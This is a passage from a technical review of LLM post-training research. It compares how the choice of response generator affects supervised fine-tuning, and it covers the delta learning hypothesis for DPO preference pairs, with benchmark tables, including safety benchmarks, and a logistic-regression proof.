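The results from Geng and colleagues and Xu and colleagues conflict less than they first appear to. Xu and colleagues' base models knew little about following instructions, so they could learn from the responses of almost any competent generator. The Tülu model had already trained on human-written answers and answers from GPT-4o, which Geng and colleagues note may have limited what further SFT could add. Both teams found Qwen2.5 72B to be a very good generator, and within that family they disagree mostly about the middle sizes. For Xu and colleagues'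 8B base model, the averages were 21.6, 21.1 and 20.1 with the 7B, 14B and 32B generators, then 31.0 with the 72B. Geng and colleagues saw steady gains over the same range.

### Cases where the strongest generator lost

Xu and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to mathematics or complex reasoning. *OpenThoughts* (2025), a project to build open training data for reasoning models, soon reported a similar result in those areas. DeepSeek-R1 was then the standard generator for such data, and it scored 8 points higher than QwQ-32B on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and 23 points higher on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam problems. But models trained on QwQ-32B's reasoning outperformed those trained on DeepSeek-R1's by an average of 1.9 points in code and 2.6 in mathematics.

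In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) set out to train a 35B Qwen model to answer questions from long documents. They changed names and numbers in public documents so that a model couldn't rely on what it remembered. Three generators then answered the same questions about the altered documents, writing out their reasoning first. The test, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks and gives credit only for answers that meet every requirement.

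| Generator | Generator's own score | Trained model's score | Generator's median reasoning length (tokens) | Trained model's median reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 | 3,764 | 4,109 |

Training on responses from any of the three generators raised the model's score above its initial 13.7. But responses from Kimi-K3, the strongest generator, led to the lowest score, nearly the same as the score with GLM-5.2, the weakest. The trained models imitated the length of their generators' reasoning. Kimi-K3 can solve hard tasks with fairly short reasoning, but the model trained on its responses learned to reason briefly without becoming as capable.

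In one task, the models had to play a grumpy neighbour who helps install a doorbell and refuses to discuss anything personal. The user asked whether the neighbour had a spare screw at home. The model trained on Kimi-K3's answers reasoned for 155 tokens, dealt with the practical side of the question and missed the personal side. The model trained on Qwen's answers used 408 tokens to check the rules one by one and identified both sides.

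The result is confounded because the best generator was also the only one from the trained model's family, and only three generators were tested. Still, the choice of generator affected the score more than filtering did. The best and worst generators differed by 3.1 points. Wu and colleagues used a filter that kept only questions the generator could answer with the document but not without it, and removing this filter in a test with 3,000 examples lowered the score by 1.4 points, from 19.2 to 17.8.

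Imitating a stronger generator can make a capable model worse. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, trained Qwen3-8B on coding solutions from the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. Its results fell by 3.25% on one programming benchmark and 10.02% on another. They attribute the losses to a mismatch in style, and Qwen3-8B improved when they preserved its own style in the solutions.

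There is much less evidence about safety. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compared four generators of training data about threat-related images, used to make a 7B vision model more cautious. Before training, attacks from the FigStep benchmark succeeded 35.6% of the time. Training on data from GPT-4o-mini cut this to 12.0%, while data from GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro helped much less. Each dataset had only 60 images and about 360 question-and-answer pairs. The generators also wrote the prompts for the images, so the difference may have come from the images and not the answers.

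### Cases where the strongest generator won

The largest gap in favour of a strong generator comes from software verification. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes training a 32B Qwen model to write proofs that Rust programs behave as specified. The verifier Verus accepts or rejects each proof, so the result does not depend on a judge's taste.

The model first trained on 6.9 million short verified programs. It then trained on a few thousand records of an AI agent working through proofs, including its reasoning, mistakes and corrections. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 powered the agent, the trained model proved 39% of 560 tasks from real systems within 100 attempts. With o4-mini, it proved 15%. When the models could also use error messages to fix failed proofs, the figures were 49% and 22%.

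The model could already prove 15% of the tasks after the first stage of training, or 20% with error messages, so records from o4-mini added almost nothing. Part of the reason may be that there were fewer of them, since the recipe keeps only records that end in a valid proof, and a weaker agent finds fewer proofs, probably on easier problems. The practical result for a developer is much the same either way, but the comparison doesn't include the number of successful records from o4-mini, so it's unclear whether they were worse or just fewer.

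In chart reading, a stronger generator made up for a much smaller training set. *ChartVerse* (2026) compared a 30B and a 235B Qwen vision model as sources of step-by-step answers to questions about charts. An 8B model trained on 100,000 examples from the 235B generator did better than one trained on 600,000 examples from the 30B generator.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, tested two 70B Llama generators of different strength. They trained a 70B base model on the Tülu 3 instruction data, then used it to help train an 8B model on the same data. Replacing the 70B model with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had gone through much broader training, raised the 8B model's average across five benchmarks by about 4%. Unlike in ordinary SFT, the 8B model learned from the probabilities that the larger model gave to every possible next token, and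 it trained partly on text it generated itself.

One control experiment by Liu and colleagues did use plain imitation, and it shows that a stronger generator doesn't always produce better training responses. They used the first 70B model to write five new responses to each prompt and trained the 8B model on those. The 70B model averaged 66.4 on the five benchmarks, but the 8B model reached only 50.5 with the regenerated responses, compared with 51.6 with the originals. The 70B model had itself been trained on the originals, so Liu and colleagues think its responses added little that was new.

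### Multilingual data and model families

Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, ran one of the broadest recent comparisons of generators. They trained 240 models on data that ten generators produced in Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. They gave each generator a score that combines the quality of its data with the gains of the models trained on it, where zero is average.

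Neither a generator's size nor its multilingual benchmark results significantly predicted its score, but only nine generators had a known size, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of size. Size predicted scores poorly mainly because model families differed so much. Gemma 3 27B came first with 0.73, while Llama 3.1 70B came ninth with 0.14. Within families, larger models scored higher. The Gemma 3 models scored 0.47 at 4B, 0.60 at 12B and 0.73 at 27B, and the Llama models scored −0.36 at 8B and 0.14 at 70B.

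The researchers recommend a generator from the trained model's own family when nothing better is known. For three of the four base models they tried, a generator from the same family was among the top two. Llama was again the exception, this time because its models were weak generators in these languages. Part of the family advantage is built into the score, which is higher for text that is already probable under the base model. A separate test in Tagalog avoided that problem by using an independent benchmark, and switching to a generator from the trained model's family improved results substantially.

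### What might explain the split

A simple explanation would be that strong generators help with hard, checkable tasks and matter less in conversation. That fits the Rust proofs and the charts, but not the mathematics and coding results from *OpenThoughts* or the losses that Huang and colleagues saw in programming. Sorting the comparisons by family works better:

| Comparison | Task | Generators from one family? | Which generator gave the better trained model? |
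|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | 11 general benchmarks | Yes | The stronger, at every step |
| *ChartVerse* | Chart reading | Yes | The stronger |
| Miranda and colleagues, Gemma 3 models | Six languages | Yes | The larger, at every step |
| Xu and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B and 27B | Conversation | Yes | The smaller, in four of five cases |
| *OpenThoughts* | Mathematics and code | No | The weaker |
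| Wu and colleagues | Long documents | No | The second strongest of three |
| *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* | Software proofs | No | The stronger, by a wide margin |

Models in the same family tend to write alike, so comparing them comes closer to changing strength alone. Most of these comparisons favour the stronger model. A comparison across families also changes the responses' style, length and closeness to the trained model, and any of these can outweigh a modest difference in strength. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) argues similarly that, in mathematical reasoning, better solutions harm a small model when they also depart from how that model reasons, and can help when the two styles already match. The 9B and 27B Gemma models remain the main exception to the within-family pattern, and family resemblance can't explain their result.

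The gap in ability between the generator and the trained model also seems to matter. In the Rust study, o4-mini solved 15% of the tasks, the same share as the trained model before it was trained on o4-mini's responses. Geng and colleagues found no benefit from SFT in that situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%, a large enough lead to outweigh any mismatch in style. The three generators for the long documents were all well above the trained model and only about six points apart, so their habits could easily matter more than their remaining differences in skill.

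Reasoning length is one such habit, though longer isn't always better. Long reasoning helped the model that answered questions from documents. *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026) tested 11 generators on a very specialized task, and the two with the longest reasoning made training collapse. Among the nine generators with complete test results, a generator's own score had practically no correlation (−0.07) with the score of the model trained on its responses.

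The trained model's size probably matters less than the textbook analogy suggests. Xu and colleagues studied models with 8B parameters or less, but the model that learned so little from Kimi-K3 had 35B. Size may still change which responses suit a model, though. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) tested a rule that compares correct answers from several generators and picks the one to which the trained model already assigns the highest probability. For a 32B model, that rule did worse than choosing at random.

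The choice of benchmark can also reverse the ranking of two generators. Wu and colleagues found that their model followed instructions much better when trained on Qwen's answers than on GLM-5.2's, scoring 71.7 against 55.7 on IFBench. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, GLM-5.2's answers gave the better model, 90.3 against 86.2. Further reinforcement learning almost eliminated the difference on CL-bench, where the two models scored 24.6 and 24.5. On a related benchmark about everyday situations, the model first trained on Qwen's answers stayed ahead, 13.8 to 9.1. A developer who tested only after SFT, or on only one benchmark, could have reached a quite different conclusion about which generator was better.

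The training method can also reverse the ranking of generators. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) describes a system in which a model learns from its own answers. Replacing those with a stronger model's answers made the results worse under DPO, but training the model to imitate the stronger model's highest-scoring answers through SFT gave slightly better results than the original system.

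## The quality gap between chosen and rejected responses

Training a capable model to imitate a weaker generator's responses usually makes it worse, but DPO can use the same responses to improve the model if each is paired with an even weaker rejected response. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis, after the quality gap, or delta, between the chosen and rejected responses. If they are right, a developer with no access to a strong generator can sometimes use two weak ones instead.

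### The hypothesis and its two conditions

The hypothesis concerns a model $M$ that a developer wants to improve, and a measure $\mu(x, y)$ of how good response $y$ is as an answer to prompt $x$. It holds that there are natural preference pairs, with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$, that meet two conditions:

1. The chosen response is no better than what $M$ can already write, so SFT on it does harm or at best doesn't help.
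2. Preference tuning on the pair improves $M$ beyond the quality of the chosen response.

The claim is only that such pairs exist. Some of the tested pairs with a positive gap did not help.

Their first test used UltraFeedback-Weak, a version of UltraFeedback with the stronger generators removed. The best of the 14 remaining models was Vicuna-33B, whose Chatbot Arena rating of 1091 was below the 1176 of the 8B Llama model they wanted to improve. SFT on the chosen responses had lowered the Llama model's average across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. DPO also raised the 3B Llama model's average from 57.8 to 59.0.

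The gains from DPO were small, but it avoided the large drop that SFT caused. On AlpacaEval 2, the 8B model's win rate rose from 24.9% to 26.3% with DPO and fell to 8.9% with SFT.

This test is imperfect because some of the chosen responses may have been better than anything the 8B model would have written. GPT-4's ratings determined which response was chosen, and even a weak model sometimes writes an excellent answer.

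### Tests with a known gap

To ensure that no chosen response could be better than what the 8B Llama model already produced, Geng and colleagues used that model's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen responses and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3. Swapping the labels lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, but swapping the labels did at least move the score in the opposite direction.

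The toy experiment with bold headings, on the 3B Llama model, gave a much larger effect. Here "quality" simply meant the number of headings in an answer. The researchers paired answers with exactly two or three headings in different ways:

| Training | Headings in chosen response | Headings in rejected response | Average headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
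| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, reversed pairs | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, no gap | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

When a model was trained with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two, it went far beyond anything in the data and eventually put almost every word in bold. DPO changed almost nothing when there was no gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so the effect came from the difference between them rather than from DPO itself.

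The result also shows a danger, because the model learned to add more headings from pairs that didn't indicate where to stop. Learning without a stopping point is useful when the model is learning to be more correct, but if the two generators also differ in some habit of style, DPO can exaggerate that habit too.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small generators

In the most practical test, Geng and colleagues started from the 8B Tülu SFT model and the prompts of the Tülu 3 preference data. They replaced the original pool of generators with two small models from one family and labelled the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected. Generating the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

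They also ran six safety benchmarks. Three measure whether a model refuses unsafe requests, and three measure whether it resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying. Higher is better in every column:

| Preference data | 11 general benchmarks | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu SFT model) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 |
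| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 |

The best small pair did as well as the Tülu 3 data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. The 0.4-point lead in model performance is best treated as a tie, since both teams picked their best run from several random seeds. The method also worked on another starting model, OLMo 2 7B, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the small Qwen pair and to 54.8 with its developers' preference data.

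The second condition clearly holds here. Qwen2.5 3B averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks, almost six points below the model trained on its answers. Qwen2.5 1.5B averages only 45.8, but using its answers as the chosen responses still improved the Tülu model by 2.1 points. On GSM8K, the Llama pair raised the Tülu model from 76.0% to 81.5%, although SFT on the same Llama 3B answers had made it worse.

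The pairs suggest what the model may have been learning. In one, 24 pupils, their teacher and an assistant each get one of 30 cupcakes. The 3B model correctly answers that four are left, while the 1.5B model leaves out the two adults and answers six. In others, the 3B model explains its answer and the 1.5B model gives only the answer. The rejected responses were also longer on average in all three datasets. The researchers suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit, a cruder flaw that would be easy to learn to avoid.

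On safety, refusals barely changed, but every dataset lowered resistance to jailbreaks. The more a dataset improved the general average, the more it lowered that resistance, though with only four datasets this could be coincidence.

Geng and colleagues offer two explanations. They suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, don't bring out useful differences in safety. For the worst case, they add that Qwen2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model (57.6 against 71.1), so on this measure the chosen responses came from the weaker model. This can't fully explain the results, because Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B (80.5 against 74.4), and training on that pair still lowered the Tülu model's score by eight points. Whatever the cause, labelling by size relies on the larger model being better at everything, and a generator's benchmark average is a poor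 guide to its safety.

### How wide the gap needs to be

The Qwen2.5 family has seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B, which makes 21 pairs of generators. Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each pair, with the larger model's responses as the chosen ones, and trained the Tülu SFT model on all 21. They measured the quality gap by having GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each generator on a scale of one to five.

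The gains grew with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same curve. This could explain why such different datasets tied, since both have gaps above that level. The dataset whose chosen responses came from Qwen2.5 1.5B did worse than its gap predicted, probably because that model is so much weaker than the Tülu model. The quality of the chosen response therefore still mattered at the bottom of the range.

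The researchers compared the best-performing dataset from each chosen generator. Once the chosen generator was about as good as the Tülu model, a stronger one added little, even though the comparison favoured larger generators. The 72B model could be paired with six other models, and only its best pairing counted, while the 1.5B model had just one possible pairing. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model also beat SFT on responses from the 72B model.

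Training on two of the 21 datasets made the Tülu model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and either the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training on these pairs, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, which the DPO loss allows because it depends only on the margin between them. Geng and colleagues hypothesize that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model being trained writes, because training then makes good behaviour less likely.

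They offer this conjecture without testing it. One of their results fits it poorly, because the 32B-over-14B dataset also paired two generators far stronger than the Tülu model, yet training on it did not reduce the model's performance below its starting point. The quality gaps between the largest models were probably small as well, so the experiment can't separate the effect of both responses being very good from the effect of their being similar in quality. Either way, a developer who replaced both generators in a pair with the strongest models available could end up with worse data.

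### Why two weak generators can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts inputs into two classes. Logistic regression is very different from a language model, but the mechanism is easier to see there.

Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution. A hidden direction $\theta^*$ in that $d$-dimensional space determines the correct label: 1 if $x$ lies on one side of the plane perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and 0 if it lies on the other. Every model in the proof is also a direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle, then

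$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

A perfect model has an angle of 0°, and one at 90° is guessing. Suppose that the trained model is right 80% of the time and that the two generators are right 70% and 60% of the time:

| Model | Accuracy | Angle from $\theta^*$ | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, $\theta_0$ | 80% | 36° | 0.809 |
| Chosen generator, $\theta_c$ | 70% | 54° | 0.588 |
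| Rejected generator, $\theta_r$ | 60% | 72° | 0.309 |

For each input, both generators supply a label, and training raises the probability of the better generator's label while lowering that of the other. The loss is a stripped-down relative of DPO's, with no reference model:

$$L = -\big[\log p_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

When the generators agree, the two terms cancel and the input teaches nothing. When they disagree, the trained model moves towards the better generator's label. Some of these moves are mistakes, because the 60% generator is sometimes right where the 70% one is wrong. Averaged over all inputs, though, the model moves in a fixed direction:

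$$v = \theta_c - \theta_r$$

where both generators have been scaled to length 1. The part of $v$ that lies along $\theta^*$ is the difference between their cosines, 0.588 − 0.309 = 0.279. It is positive whenever the chosen generator is the more accurate of the two, however bad both may be. That is the central idea of the proof. Each generator alone would pull the trained model towards a worse direction, while the difference between them still contains a component pointing at the truth.

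The rest of $v$ comes from the generators' errors, and training adds those to the model too. Write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of the three unit-length directions that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Training initially improves the model if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle > 0$$

The first term is the useful signal, which in the example equals 0.279 × (1 − 0.809²), or about 0.096. The factor in brackets shrinks as the trained model improves, because a model that already points in nearly the right direction has less to correct.

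The second term is the noise. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. The noise therefore does harm when the generators' errors point the same way as the errors the trained model already makes, because training then reinforces the model's errors.

High dimension helps because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If the generators' errors are random, the noise term in this example is typically about $0.59/\sqrt{d-1}$. With 10 dimensions that is 0.20, twice the useful signal, so training could easily fail to improve the model. With 2,000 dimensions it is about 0.013, roughly a seventh of the signal. Geng and colleagues calculate that above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such generator pairs improve the trained model. Their bound is cautious,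 and the estimate here suggests that fewer than 100 dimensions would be enough for at least 90% of pairs to satisfy the condition.

The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. With the noise set to zero, the model's accuracy peaks at about 80.2% as it moves along $v$, then declines. If training never stopped, the model would end up pointing along $v$, with an accuracy of about 57%, lower than that of either generator. The theorem therefore specifies a limited amount of training. DPO also partly limits this movement, because a pair has less influence as its margin grows.

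The Tülu model's gain of 6.2 points is far bigger than anything in this example, so the theorem can't account for its size. Real generators' errors also aren't random, because language models learn from much of the same text and probably share many misconceptions. According to the formula, errors shared with the trained model do the most harm when the chosen generator has more of them than the rejected generator, and they help when the rejected generator has more. The proof is best read as an explanation of how a model can learn from two weaker ones at all.

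### The generator gap and the gap within each pair

The quality gap within a pair of responses can differ a good deal from the average gap between the two generators. One pair may contain a right and a wrong answer, while another contains two nearly identical ones. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated the gap between generators from the gap within each pair, using 16,500 mathematics problems and Nemotron-8B, a model trained to reason step by step.

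The first experiment checked that the hypothesis holds for reasoning. One dataset paired correct DeepSeek-R1 solutions with incorrect ones, as judged by an automatic checker. The other used two much weaker models, with s1-7B's solutions as chosen and s1-3B's as rejected, and no check of the answers. DPO on either dataset improved Nemotron-8B by about the same amount, while SFT on the s1-7B solutions made it worse.

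Lee and colleagues next widened the generator gap by taking the chosen solutions from progressively better models, up to the 49B Nemotron, while always taking the rejected ones from s1-3B. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but scores on science questions and programming, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. They suggest that Nemotron-8B was already so good at mathematics that it had little left to gain.

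A judge, gpt-oss-120b, also rated each solution from one to five on qualities such as step coherence, which is whether every step follows from the last. With s1-3B writing the rejected responses, the average gap in step coherence was 0.96 points when s1-7B wrote the chosen responses and 2.08 when Nemotron-49B did. Most of that increase was already present with Nemotron-8B, and replacing it with the 49B model added only 0.07.

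They attribute the gains outside mathematics to the wider gap. But the model that wrote the rejected responses was held fixed, so using a better model for the chosen responses raised their quality and the gap by the same amount. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two caused the gains.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested how much of the quality gap within a pair depends on whether the final answers are correct. They generated all the solutions with one model, Nemotron-4B, and paired them in every combination of correct and incorrect. Training on these pairs raised Nemotron-8B's mathematics score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four cases. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones gave the largest gain, but even the reverse gave some improvement.

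Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the answer. This is plausible for pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, but less so for the reversed pairs. Better reasoning generally leads to more correct answers, so preferring the wrong answer should tend to mean preferring the worse reasoning too. Some of the gain may have come from training on these solutions, regardless of how they were labeled. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which would slightly inflate every trained model's score relative to the untrained model's. In the experiments on Llama models, by contrast, reversing the labels did lower the score.

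The quality gap within each pair proved useful for filtering. Lee and colleagues took pairs with a chosen response from s1-32B and a rejected one from s1-3B, and selected those with the widest gap on each of five qualities. A model trained on 5,000 of the selected pairs scored within 0.65 percentage points of the 60% reached with all 16,500 pairs on hard mathematics problems. Even training on 1,000 pairs improved the model, by up to 2.3 points on those problems. Step coherence was the most reliable basis for selection, although 87% of the 1,000 pairs selected for it were also selected for a coherent overall strategy.

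They report no comparison with 5,000 randomly chosen pairs. A random subset might have done nearly as well, since preference tuning often gives diminishing returns from more data. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that training didn't need all 16,500 pairs than that the filter chose well.

### How Olmo 3 used the method

Olmo 3 uses delta learning in the preference stage for both its reasoning models and its Instruct models, which answer without writing out their reasoning. The preference data for the reasoning models pairs chosen responses from Qwen3-32B with rejected responses from Qwen3-0.6B, which is about the widest gap in generator strength possible within one model family.

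Qwen3-32B, however, is a strong generator, roughly level with the finished 32B Olmo model on many benchmarks and well above most 7B models, so this isn't a test of learning from weak responses. The developers kept the wide quality gap from delta learning but dropped the constraint on the chosen response. They report that the models improved at each stage (SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning), and that DPO improved the models' reasoning beyond what SFT alone could achieve and prepared them for reinforcement learning.

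For the Instruct models, the developers first tried to update the OLMo 2 recipe by using better models to generate the responses. This brought no gain. They thought the responses were all too good to provide a contrast. Judged pairs with a deliberately wider quality gap did better than the OLMo 2 data, and adding pairs labelled by model size helped further. The developers also included multi-turn conversations and controlled response lengths to teach the models to be concise.

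The clearest practical reason not to upgrade every generator is that the rejected responses may become nearly as good as the chosen ones. This can happen when a developer replaces a mixed pool of models with uniformly strong ones, then keeps the best and worst response to each prompt. A score-based filter can detect that the gap is small, but it can't supply a weaker response.

### Evidence that the chosen response matters more

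Pan and colleagues also started from the 8B Tülu SFT model but reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They found that the quality of the chosen response matters most and that the gap matters little.

One experiment used five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, gathered from several sources and ranked by a 27B reward model. Before training, the model won 12.7% of comparisons on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval 2. When the chosen response was always the best of the five, the trained model won 36.5% if the rejected response was the worst and 33.6% if it was the second best. When the rejected response was always the worst, the win rate varied much more, from 25.8% if the chosen response was the second worst to 36.5% if it was the best.

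That second series has the same flaw as the experiment with s1-3B, because a better chosen response also widens the gap. Comparing across the two series avoids this problem. Choosing the best response over the second best gives an average gap of 2.3 reward points, and choosing the second worst over the worst gives 3.6. The first pairing won by almost eight percentage points despite its narrower gap.

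They then built six more datasets to pull the two factors apart. Two of these keep the chosen responses of another dataset and exchange only the rejected ones. In order of the chosen responses' average reward, which is negative on this scale, the results were:

| Average reward of chosen responses | Average gap | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
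| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rate falls with every drop in the quality of the chosen responses, regardless of how the gap changes. With identical chosen responses, a wider gap raised the win rate by 1.4 points in one case and 0.8 in the other, averaged over three runs. These comparisons give the cleanest separation in either study between the effect of the gap and the effect of the chosen responses' quality.

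Better chosen responses helped less on benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2. Of the two datasets with gaps of about 3.5, training on the one with better chosen responses gave scores 8.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, about three points higher on tests of knowledge and instruction-following, and 0.7 points higher on GSM8K. Responses at different quality levels also came from different mixtures of generators, so style may have changed along with quality.

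Pan and colleagues support their finding with a formula for the model that would minimize the DPO loss, if the chosen and rejected responses were independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

Training starts from the reference model and raises the probability of whatever is more common among chosen responses than among rejected ones. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the reference and rejected distributions cancel, and the trained model reproduces the chosen distribution. From this and similar cases, they argue that it would be unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the chosen responses.

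Their formula doesn't always impose that ceiling. Take a question with one right and one wrong answer. Suppose the reference model is right 30% of the time, the chosen responses 20% and the rejected responses 10%. The right answer is twice as common among chosen as among rejected responses, and the wrong answer 0.89 times as common. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.3 × 2 = 0.60 for the right answer and 0.7 × 0.89 = 0.62 for the wrong one, so the trained model is right about 49% of the time. That is more often than either the chosen responses or the reference model, as the delta learning hypothesis predicts. A smaller $\beta$ would raise the trained model's accuracy further.

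They also prove that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that is missing from the data, but the proof assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its responses, so training on one response can change the probability of others. For example, the model that learned to write 81 headings was trained on answers with no more than three.

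### Whether the two findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team varied. Pan and colleagues mostly used gaps that were already substantial, and Geng and colleagues also found that widening a gap has little effect once it is large enough. The narrowest gap in the six datasets, 1.34 reward points, can't be compared with the 0.55-point threshold because the two scales come from different judges. If that gap is above the threshold, the small effect of widening it is what we would expect from both studies' findings.

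The chosen responses also differed in how they compared with the trained model's own. Pan and colleagues found that SFT alone on their best UltraFeedback responses raised the Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.7% to 35.8%. A version of DPO that used the same responses as chosen, with rejected responses sampled from the model during training, reached 37.6%. They had predicted the similarity from a proof that this version of DPO is approximately SFT with a penalty for straying from the reference model. Most of the improvement comes from imitation when the chosen responses are that good, but when they are no better than the trained model's own, the model can learn only from the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses.

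The choice of benchmarks explains some of the remaining difference. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on a judge's preference between two conversational answers, which seems to depend strongly on the quality of the chosen training responses. Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or code.

Even on AlpacaEval 2, a strong generator was not essential. The Tülu model reached 36.1% after training to prefer Qwen2.5 3B's answers over the 1.5B model's, close to the 36.5% it reached with the best and worst UltraFeedback responses. Qwen2.5 3B itself scores 17.8%. The two teams used different settings and numbers of prompts, so the comparison is approximate, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can get. The result may also depend on the particular pair of models, since Curci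 and colleagues got worse results from two fixed generators than from a varied pool.

Studies disagree about whether it helps to keep improving chosen responses that are already better than the trained model's own. Pan and colleagues found that further improvement kept helping, while Geng and colleagues found that it soon stopped mattering and, with a 72B model over a 32B one, did harm. Pan and colleagues measured the quality of each response with a reward model, while Geng and colleagues judged quality mostly by which model had written the responses. A stronger generator raises the average quality of the chosen responses, but it also changes their style and how likely the trained model would have been to write them, and these changes may cancel some of the benefit.

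## The trained model's own responses compared with other models' responses

A response's similarity to what the trained model already writes could matter independently of the generator's strength, and it could help on both sides of a preference pair. If the chosen response is similar, the model can learn it with a small change that is less likely to disrupt its other skills. If the rejected response is a mistake the model actually makes, DPO lowers the probability of that mistake, which seems more useful than training the model to avoid errors it would never make. The evidence is better for the benefit from similar chosen responses than for the benefit from similar rejected ones.

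Researchers often measure how close a response is to the reference model's own writing by the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to it. The probability of the whole response is misleading, because any long text is unlikely to appear word for word. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, scored faulty programs that a 14B reference model had written. The programs averaged 241 tokens, with a log-probability of −0.087 per token, so the model had less than one chance in a billion of writing a typical one again exactly.

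### Whether DPO can learn from very unlikely responses

Some researchers argue that DPO can't learn from a chosen response that the reference model would almost never write. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, make this case for models that describe images, where the aim is to reduce hallucinations (details that are not in the picture). They start from the goal behind DPO, which rewards good responses but subtracts $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a sum over all possible responses:

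$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty for giving a response any fixed probability grows without limit as the reference model's probability for that response approaches zero. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can never learn such a response through DPO.

However, language models give every possible token some probability, so the penalty is large but finite. Suppose that the reference model gives a response a probability of $10^{-30}$ and training would raise it to 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, this change is worthwhile if the response's reward is at least about 6.6 higher than that of the model's usual output. In the preference model behind DPO, people would choose a response with that advantage more than 99% of the time.

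Another version of the argument relies on DPO giving a pair less weight as its margin grows. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) reason in *P2-DPO* that as the reference probability of the chosen response approaches zero, the ratio $R(y_w)$ goes to infinity and the pair's weight falls to zero.

Low probability alone doesn't stop DPO from learning, because DPO uses the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, and the two start out equal. Every response therefore begins with a log-ratio of 0 and every pair with a weight of 0.5, whether the chosen response has a probability of one in ten or $10^{-30}$.

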